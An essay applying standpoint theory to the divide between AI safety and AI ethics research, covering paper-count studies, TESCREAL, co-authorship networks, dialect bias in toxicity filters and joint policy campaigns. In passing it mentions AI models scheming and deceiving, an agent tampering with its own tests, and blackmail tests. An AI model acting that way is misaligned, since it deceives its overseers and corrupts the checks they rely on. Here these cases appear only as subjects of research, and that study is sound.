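Scientists often write as though nobody in particular had made their observations. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, called this "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She argued that every observer has a body, a history and instruments, which reveal some things and hide others. Even a space probe's picture of Jupiter is made from signals that people selected and coloured. Haraway still wanted objectivity, but thought people could achieve it only by admitting that their view is partial. If a researcher says where she is looking from,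 others can work out what she may have missed and hold her to account for it.

People choose a benchmark's questions, its language and what counts as a mistake, and a fairly small number of employees draw up a company's list of catastrophic capabilities. Yet both the benchmark score and the list can seem to reflect no particular perspective.

### Standpoint theory and strong objectivity

Standpoint theory adds that some positions are better than others for starting an inquiry. Hegel thought one could understand the relationship between master and slave better from the slave's life than from the master's, and Marx made a similar claim about workers. Feminists adapted the idea in the 1970s. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives its fullest defence. (This is Sandra Harding, not the Jacqueline Harding who wrote with Kirk-Giannini about the definition of AI safety.)

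Her main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees powerful men to spend their days on abstract ideas. The better women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work. A sociologist who starts from such men's lives may treat care as something women do by nature, and never ask who assigned it to them or what would happen to the economy without it.

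In Harding's view, marginalised lives supply the questions for research, "not the solutions". The answer to a question about Dutch benefit claimants may lie in a tax official's files. Starting from marginalised lives doesn't guarantee good research, and anyone can do it. Hegel analysed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's perspective without being a slave himself, and Harding expects men to produce feminist knowledge by listening, reading and examining their own part in gender inequality.

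She also explains why ordinary scientific method isn't enough. When different researchers repeat an experiment, the biases on which they differ tend to show up, but an assumption they all share does not. If ten laboratories test a sleeping pill only on men, they can repeat one another's trials and never learn that women break the drug down more slowly. Something similar happened with zolpidem, for which American regulators halved the recommended dose for women only in 2013, about twenty years after approving the drug.

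Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", in which researchers investigate themselves as critically as they investigate their subject. They examine how they chose the problem, defined its concepts, and tested the hypothesis, and they involve people whom their profession has excluded. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) adds that neutrality can hinder objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a project from the start. In the ten laboratories, a scientist who prided himself on neutrality might have dismissed a complaint about the missing women as politics.

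### Does this make truth relative?

Harding and Haraway both reject the idea that each group has its own truth, although critics often understand standpoint theory that way. Harding writes that feminist and sexist theories usually contradict each other, as the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round do, so they can't both be right. *The myth of pure science*, a later essay by Harding, starts from the observation that "nobody wants biased research". Haraway considers relativism another version of the god trick, since a person who declares all views equally good also avoids saying where she stands.

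One real difficulty with standpoint theory is Harding's claim that values that advance democracy have "systematically" led to less distorted beliefs than other values have. This is a historical generalisation that someone would have to check case by case. Another difficulty is that marginalised people disagree with one another. An illustrator may want to stop companies from training models on her pictures, while a blind person depends on such a model to describe what is in front of him. A researcher following standpoint theory would talk to both of them before settling on a question, but she couldn't use the theory to decide which of them is right about copyright.

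Haraway wrote that there is no single feminist standpoint, warned against romanticising the views of less powerful people, and insisted that their standpoints are not "innocent". She wished Harding had remembered that revolutions don't always set people free.

### What it implies for AI research

Applied to AI, the theory holds that the mix of people in a field affects which harms researchers notice and what they accept as evidence. It doesn't follow that a finding is true because of who made it. Buolamwini began her work because software failed on her face, but the test that embarrassed Microsoft and IBM used photographs of other people and a method anyone could repeat.

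In *Abstracted Away* (2026), graduate students Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa describe an introductory data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. The instructions were to delete the records of people whose data lay too far from the norm, as "noise" that would make the model worse. The students realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. A discussion question was about how the model might fail such people, but everyone then had to continue with the cleaned data, and a program marked the results.

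Deleting outliers is sometimes right, such as when a typing error gives a patient's age as 900. But an unusual medical history belongs to a real person, whom an insurer may one day score. Raman and her co-authors noticed this because of who they were, though any student could have investigated it by testing the model on the deleted records. Whoever wrote the discussion question had evidently thought of the problem too, but nobody had the job of doing anything about it.

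Raman and colleagues base their account on 16 hours of recorded conversation among three people at private American universities. These conversations are good evidence of how a harm can disappear during routine work, but they can't show how often this happens.

Standpoint theory is about people whom society puts at a disadvantage, which doesn't describe a well-paid programmer with an unpopular opinion. Safety researchers might still say that they were outsiders too, since most machine learning experts laughed at talk of superintelligence for years. Haraway's more general idea fits them better. An engineer who trains agents every day is well placed to notice one tampering with its own tests, much as a tenant is well placed to notice that a screening service has confused her with somebody else.

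### What 69,290 papers are about

In the largest study of what each field publishes, from November 2026, Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences had accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO) cover ethics and society. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second, more detailed round left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

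Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from Wynter's account of "Man," stated beforehand which results would contradict them, and found that all three held. They had expected research on racial harm to be absent from the places where safety research appears, safety researchers to rely on measurements of models, and papers to describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure causes it.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
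|---|---|---|
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 | 5% to 7% throughout |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Includes a study with human participants | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on a system in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers (1.8%) |

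The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. The growth in ethics papers counts against the claim that interest in catastrophe has drawn research away from present harms, though ethics might have grown faster without that interest. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

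Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a column in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for looking inside image generators, and the other uses Indigenous thought to discuss the control of general AI. By comparison, about one in ten ethics papers mentions race. Of the 254 papers in which race is a substantial topic, 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without specifying which ones.

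The findings about evidence fit standpoint theory well. Among the 77 papers that name Black communities, 21% use data from participants, 19% draw on systems in use and 14% include audits. Safety researchers rarely use these kinds of evidence. Obermeyer's team needed a hospital's records to discover that a program underestimated how ill Black patients were, and could not have learned this from scores on a standard test.

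Silva and Oduro also found that 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, are on the topics closest to catastrophe. Fourteen deal with scheming and deception, eleven with tests for dangerous capabilities, two with controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and one with biological risks. Nearly three-quarters of safety papers are about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

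Most safety research is fairly ordinary engineering on existing models. This is awkward both for critics who describe the field as preoccupied with doomsday and for safety researchers who justify it by the threat of extinction. Those researchers can answer that interpretability may one day help people detect a scheming model, and that each paper was assigned only one main topic. Much of the work on catastrophic risk also appears outside conferences. Anthropic, for example, published its blackmail tests itself.

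### How far the counts can be trusted

The study covers only abstracts from the main conference programmes, so it misses discussion of race that appears only in the body of a paper. It also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Two further problems affect the main comparisons.

Some of the gap between the 11% of safety papers and the 78% of ethics papers whose abstracts mention harm to people comes from how the papers were counted and selected. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be among the 89% of safety papers counted as not mentioning it. Ethics papers were in the sample because they dealt with harm to people and groups.

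The other is the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition from companies' frontier frameworks and classified most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge that this makes the separation of race from safety "partly true by construction" and offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. But one of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, depends on which papers the model labelled as safety. Most of the 254 papers about race would be safety papers under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer.

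Of the 254 papers, only 3 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Research showing that toxicity filters penalise speakers of African American English presents this as a fairness problem, even though a safety measure causes it. One exception, which also appeared at an ethics conference, used the history of community road safety to argue for a different idea of AI safety.

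How safety is defined also affects how much it appears to have grown. Roytburg and Miller counted research on robustness and explanation as safety. Among the papers included in both studies, Silva and Oduro's model classified as safety only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller did. Under the broader definition, safety would presumably have started from a much higher level and grown less dramatically.

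A second language model matched the first on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper for the second round. It matched on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the paper, and chance alone could have produced much of that 85%. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models might have made. The labels for race were more reliable, and four of the five errors found in them were papers about Black communities that the first model had missed.

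Silva and Oduro looked for mentions of race only in safety and ethics papers, so their study can't show whether safety researchers neglect race more than researchers in other areas of machine learning, such as computer vision or recommendation systems. If papers in those areas also hardly mention race, the explanation may lie in computer science as a whole.

### Who belongs to each field

Women make up 22% of the AI workforce worldwide and hold fewer than 14% of its executive positions, according to figures quoted in *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025). These figures cover AI as a whole, and data on the two fields separately are patchier. Many safety researchers come from effective altruism. In the movement's 2022 member survey, roughly two-thirds of respondents were men and three-quarters were white, though the figures for people who work on AI safety may differ.

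Cupać argues that the shortage of women makes biased systems more likely, and cites a hiring program that Amazon abandoned after it marked down CVs that mentioned women's organisations. Amazon had trained the program on past applications, most of them from men. Its own specialists discovered the fault, so a mostly male industry can notice this kind of bias, but a more mixed team might have suspected the training data from the start and saved a few years of work.

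AI ethics has a better record on gender than on geography. In a review of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022, 84% of the papers analysed relied only on participants from Western countries, and 63% only on Americans. In Silva and Oduro's data, 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1%) are mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. There seems to be no comparable count for safety.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues criticised AI ethics from the inside. They read four years of papers from FAccT and AIES and recorded whether each one dealt with a concrete use of AI or people's actual experience, and whether it considered marginalised groups and, if so, named them. They found the aims of most papers commendable but the treatment of marginalised groups "shallow". As Silva and Oduro note, Birhane and her colleagues blamed this partly on Western philosophy,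 which tends to treat ethics as a search for theoretical answers that apply everywhere. Haraway's god trick therefore appears in AI ethics too. A paper might, for example, compare five mathematical definitions of fairness without asking anyone a bank had refused a loan.

### Money and networks

Safety research has developed around a close community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call it an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce AI risks, and realises only later that one community has influenced most of her major decisions.

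Every profession has its journals, mentors and prizes, so a network isn't suspicious in itself, but it causes problems if its members mistake repetition for independent confirmation. For example, a forecaster, a career adviser and a grant-maker might all tell a student that superintelligence is ten years away. If all three got the figure from the same forum post, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the post itself.

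The community does invite some criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about the risks of AI. It also chose the judges. When someone posted the introduction of Ahmed's paper on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, all three comments were about how hard it was to read. Three comments are weak evidence of how the community responds to criticism.

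Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Their insularity may be lessening. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at ordinary machine learning and language conferences, where reviewers don't have to share the safety community's beliefs, though those papers are mostly the less speculative ones.

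A few people who made fortunes in technology have paid for much of AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, and Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn have also given heavily. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a Future Fund, which Ahmed and colleagues say strengthened the community and its influence before the exchange went bankrupt that November. Researchers who depend on so few donors have reason to keep them interested, and these donors are unlikely to have much experience of eviction or benefit checks.

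Critical researchers have fewer patrons of this kind and much less money. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million, mainly from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. But the wider field of AI ethics has also depended on technology companies. Gebru and Mitchell did some of their best-known work at Google, and Google sponsored FAccT until 2021, when the conference suspended the sponsorship shortly after the company fired Mitchell. *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

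Money also affects which data people collect. Klein and D'Ignazio point to the artist Mimi Ọnụọha's *Library of Missing Datasets*, a catalog of data that nobody has gathered. Landlords' eviction histories would be one example. Researchers can't audit what no one has recorded, and companies seldom pay for records that might embarrass them or their customers.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House's science office, raised the question of control in the title of their *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?". According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against a narrow technical approach and wanted researchers to consider a system together with the people and institutions around it. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still help a government cut off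 innocent families if officials use it for that.

Lazar helped to organise a workshop on this approach at Stanford that November. It brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). One participant, Rishi Bommasani, suggested that the public can't tell where to intervene until companies reveal more about how they develop their models, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The participants came from industry and academia, but standpoint theory would have researchers listen to tenants and data workers too, preferably before deciding what to study.

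### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres explain the outlook of AI's builders and many of its safety researchers by their intellectual history. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance human beings), two related movements called Extropianism and singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through space), Rationalism (the online community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. As set out in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* and in Silva and Oduro's account, the argument runs roughly like this:

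1. British and American eugenicists of the early twentieth century ranked people by supposed intelligence and wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Transhumanists kept the goal of improving humanity but preferred technology to selective breeding.
3. The later movements grew out of transhumanism or share many of its ideas and members.
4. These movements supply much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence.
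5. The eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive there. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and the language of safety helps the builders avoid accountability.

Some evidence supports this history. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks has a short section on "dysgenic" pressures, the worry that intellectually talented people might have too few children. Bostrom didn't think this was likely to matter, since IQ scores were rising and he expected genetic engineering to arrive first. Still, someone with a different background might not have included it among the risks.

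The fifth step is much harder to establish, because people can adopt an idea from a movement without adopting the movement's prejudices. It needs evidence about particular organisations and systems, which tracing where an idea came from can't provide.

The main objection to the thesis is that a belief's origins don't show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and the eugenicist Ronald Fisher made the p-value a standard tool. Researchers who test algorithms for racial bias use both, and few people would call their results worthless for that reason. Not everyone who fears AI comes from this tradition, either. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Hinton became alarmed in 2023 after watching the progress of neural networks,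 which he had studied for half his life.

People from the same intellectual tradition also reach opposite conclusions. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the TESCREAL ideologies. If one tradition produces both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to prohibit it, knowing that someone belongs to it tells us little about whether their view of the danger is correct.

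Defenders of the thesis can find a good reply in Harding's work, though she was not writing about AI. Scientific methods test hypotheses that somebody has already proposed, but they don't reveal the ones nobody thought of. Knowing who chose the problems and what they took for granted can help find those. People who learned to think of intelligence as a single scale, with humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top, may not ask what a system is good for, who needs it, or who decided what to measure. Knowing where the argument that AI might cause extinction came from can't refute it, but can suggest questions its proponents have overlooked.

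Silva and Oduro go further and attribute the neglect of anti-Blackness in safety research to the field's origins. Their counts are consistent with this, but also with more ordinary explanations. Researchers specialise, and someone who wants to publish on racial bias will probably send the paper to a conference where the reviewers know the subject. The part of safety research closest to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the theory of rational agents, has also become marginal. It accounted for about six conference papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, while the field as a whole grew more than thirtyfold. Most of the newcomers are machine learning researchers, and many of them may never have read any transhumanist philosophy.

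Strong objectivity applies to critics too. Their tradition starts from injustices that people have lived through and recorded, so it is poorly equipped to study a harm that has no victims yet. This may be one reason why so many critics in 2023 argued that language models didn't really work, while few considered how companies and governments would use them if they did.

A safety team can look for questions it has missed without first settling the history. It could have speakers of African American English test its toxicity filter before release, or ask the workers who label violent text what the guidelines leave out. The team could then check their answers as it would any other evidence.

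## How much the two fields work together, and whether they should

A safety team that wants to know whether its toxicity filter treats speakers of African American English fairly could ask colleagues in AI ethics, who have studied such filters for years. But people in the two fields seldom write papers together.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how much the two fields work together using the 6,442 papers from twelve conferences that they had sorted by keyword. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from their safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed. Each author's score combined the scores of all their papers. Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, and linked each pair who had written one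 together.

Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join two authors from the same field. That share was 83.1%. It would have been about 50% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

The method makes some of this similarity unavoidable. An author's field depends on the keywords in their papers, and co-authors have at least one paper in common. If two people write a paper about jailbreaks together, that paper moves both of them towards "safety", and the study also counts it as a link between them. Another difficulty is that 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) fit the overall 83.1% exactly if everyone counted belongs to one field or the other, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to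 a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the people in the network.

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% appearing on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking someone in safety to someone in ethics. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Evidently a few prolific people connect most of this network whatever the labels are. Better evidence of a real but modest separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

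### Four ways of dealing with the other field

People can also engage with a field without writing papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such engagement in 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The combinations of high and low scores define four modes.

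| Mode | What the researchers do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both fields' concerns without discussing where they conflict | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | Work on a shared problem while being open about disagreements | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
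| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field's position | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers whose full text was available. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate. For example, someone writing about how to appeal a loan decision may have no reason to discuss deceptive AI.

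Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though this compares 26 papers with six. "Radical confrontation" is a harsh label for some of the confrontational papers. One example is the argument that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it often does, which is an ordinary factual criticism. Safety researchers also do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which the sample may not capture.

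The model's labels are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons, changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, and got 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were. Only 100 of the 272 papers were randomly sampled from those the model had labeled disengaged. If 1% of all the disengaged labels were wrong, the model missed about 34 papers that belong in the other modes, which together have only 163. Engagement is clearly rare, but the exact counts could easily change.

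About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, including whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers is about making models robust against attack, a topic that a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

### Filters that mistake a dialect for abuse

Toxicity filters show what technical cooperation could achieve. Developers use them to clean training data and to block abusive requests and answers. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one on about 25,000 tweets that paid workers had labelled. The filter wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. As in *Gender Shades*, the accuracy figures hid the problem. Overall accuracy was higher for African American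 English (94.3% against 87.5%) because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, and a filter that flags nearly everything will then usually match their labels.

The problem began with how people labelled the tweets. When Sap and colleagues told a new set of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share who said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which raters who held more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. Sap and colleagues had to guess each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, and they assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. Their experiment with the workers is stronger evidence because only the information about the tweets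 changed.

A language model can inherit the problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. All four worked, but they also made the model worse at handling harmless text in African American English. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with every method as they increased its strength. People who compared the outputs also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English, so a user might have to switch to standard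 English to get a sensible answer.

The bias can enter at other stages too. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) tested 16 filters that developers use to select training text and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream white English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often disfavour the dialect.

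Safety researchers also have a reason to fix this, because a filter that misreads a dialect can miss harmful requests. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested several filters on the same image requests in standard English and five other dialects. One filter's false alarms on harmless requests rose from 15.6% in standard English to 32.4% in African American English. The gap disappeared when the researchers retrained that filter on equal amounts of each dialect. OpenAI's moderation tool raised hardly any false alarms in standard English, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English and 26.9% in African American English. A language model wrote the dialect versions, so real speakers might get different results.

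That remedy needs both fields. Safety engineers know how to build a filter and how attackers get around it, while many ethics researchers know how to work with speakers of a dialect to find out which sentences they consider abusive. Together they could set limits on false alarms and missed abuse for each dialect. They would still have to decide how many harmless messages a filter may block for every abusive one it catches. Black users might choose differently from the company, since they receive a lot of the abuse and also have many of their harmless messages blocked.

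### Evaluations and open-weight models

Both fields also worry about whether tests measure what they are supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this concern in about three-quarters of the papers from each side that engaged with or combined both fields. One of their examples from safety is a method for detecting lies from a model's internal activity. The method may detect whether a sentence contains a word like "not" instead of whether the sentence is false. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar fault because it predicted costs instead of illness.

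Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. Under such a test, a company could not raise its safety score by blocking more people who write in dialect.

Cooperation is harder on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the two fields' aims can conflict. A developer can't recall the weights after publishing them, and users can strip out the safeguards, so safety researchers worry about misuse. Critical scholars worry more about a few companies controlling access. With open weights, a community could adapt a model to its own dialect without asking permission, and it wouldn't lose the model if the company changed its plans. One compromise is to release a model to selected researchers first and to everyone later if they find no serious danger. But whoever chooses the researchers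 and decides what counts as serious would still control access.

### Who joins whose campaigns

Bristow and colleagues list several open letters supported by people in both fields, including one from 2024 on sexual deepfakes and other harmful imitations of real people. The safety researcher Andrew Critch organised it, and both Yoshua Bengio and Joy Buolamwini signed it. The signatories called for specific laws against a harm that was already happening, and people could support the letter without taking a position on superintelligence.

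Since 2025, the two fields' clearest common cause has been opposition to federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides US states' AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing those state laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the ban, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state laws since December 2025. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reported similar opposition from civil rights advocates, who feared that federal policy would stop states from regulating discriminatory AI.

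This alliance was easy to form because broad pre-emption threatened laws that each field wanted. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and California's SB 53 dealt with catastrophic risk. A ban on state AI laws could have blocked both.

Two letters to Senate leaders in September 2026 suggest that the alliance extends to general safety standards but not to discrimination in housing and credit. One asked for binding federal safety standards that states could add to. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the research group FAR.AI signed it, as did the consumer and democracy groups Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. The other, sent two days earlier by nine civil rights, housing and consumer organisations, was about discrimination in housing and credit. It objected to a bill that would let firms try out AI in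 financial services while exempt from some of the usual rules. Common Cause signed that letter too, but no AI safety organisation did.

In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action had threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation. Safety had become a demand on the political left, which already included many critics of the industry.

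The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence drew a wide range of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Its preamble mentioned civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction. But the names the institute publicised did not include any of the four people who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*. The signatories' range was more political and religious than academic, and the statement did little to reconcile the people who had quarrelled in 2023.

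In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Those two groups agree on little besides their criticism of Anthropic, so the statement is weak evidence that safety and critical ethics are growing closer.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

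In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) explain why such alliances can work without agreement on principles. They borrow Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement decide what to do without settling why. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

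According to Stix and Maas, this approach suits problems that need action soon, before people can resolve their disagreement. They suggest applying it to the military use of AI, disinformation, surveillance and manipulation, and decisions about when to publish research that others could misuse. A critical scholar who wants to restrict surveillance because police use it against migrants can vote for the same restriction as a longtermist who fears that a future regime could use it to stay in power forever.

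Stix and Maas expect agreements like this to reduce public confusion and give governments one coherent proposal instead of two rival ones. They point to the scientists who united against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. They contrast these scientists with nanotechnology researchers, who may have lost influence by quarrelling in public in 2003. These examples are suggestive, but Stix and Maas picked them to illustrate the point, and many united campaigns have failed.

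They also describe three weaknesses. An agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying. If Congress offered strict rules on catastrophic risk in return for cancelling state laws on discrimination, some safety groups might accept, and their civil rights allies would feel betrayed. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. Finally, a vague agreement may achieve nothing. Every AI company can endorse "responsible AI", but a rule requiring companies to publish a filter's error rates for each dialect is much harder to evade.

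Some supporters of a broad coalition argue that both kinds of harm arise because a few companies make decisions that affect everyone and answer to almost nobody. This is a good reason to campaign together for outside audits and legal liability, but it is less helpful when remedies conflict. For example, strict licensing of the largest models might reduce the risk of catastrophe but also protect the biggest companies from competitors, and agreeing on the cause of the harms doesn't settle which effect matters more.

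### Reasons to stay apart

Closer cooperation could make both fields lose focus. If funders began to favour joint projects, an engineer studying whether models hide their plans might have to add a section on fairness that helped nobody. Roytburg and Miller also mention engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into requirements for training a model. The work on dialect partly answers this complaint, because engineers can use an error rate for each group as a requirement. But such a requirement wouldn't satisfy the activists who refused to automate their records of murdered women. Stix and Maas themselves don't want the fields to merge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend sharing problems but leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should merge.

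Critics have more to fear from co-optation, in which a stronger partner adopts a weaker one's language but ignores its demands. A joint programme might easily follow the priorities of safety's richer donors. A company could add a chapter on fairness to its safety report and keep selling the same product to landlords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this risk in compartmentalised coexistence, where people can cite the other field's concerns to deflect criticism without changing their own work.

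Emily Bender objected in 2023 even to calling the dispute a "schism", because the word suggests a single community that has split. Bristow and colleagues think few people reject cooperation altogether. They report that some critics would welcome it if safety researchers acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Many safety researchers could accept this condition, since they can acknowledge that companies benefit and still believe the danger is real.

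The best argument for keeping the two fields separate is that independent critics find mistakes that partners overlook or are too polite to mention. If Gebru and Bender had been running a joint project with the Future of Life Institute in 2023, they would have found it awkward to say whom the pause letter had left out.

Independence does little good, however, if nobody writes criticism or the people criticised never read it. Of the 3,536 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's model classified, only 91 engaged closely with the other field, whether to challenge it or to find common ground. Ethics researchers could audit a safety team's filter without joining the team or taking its money. They would need access to the filter and a guarantee that they could publish whatever they found.
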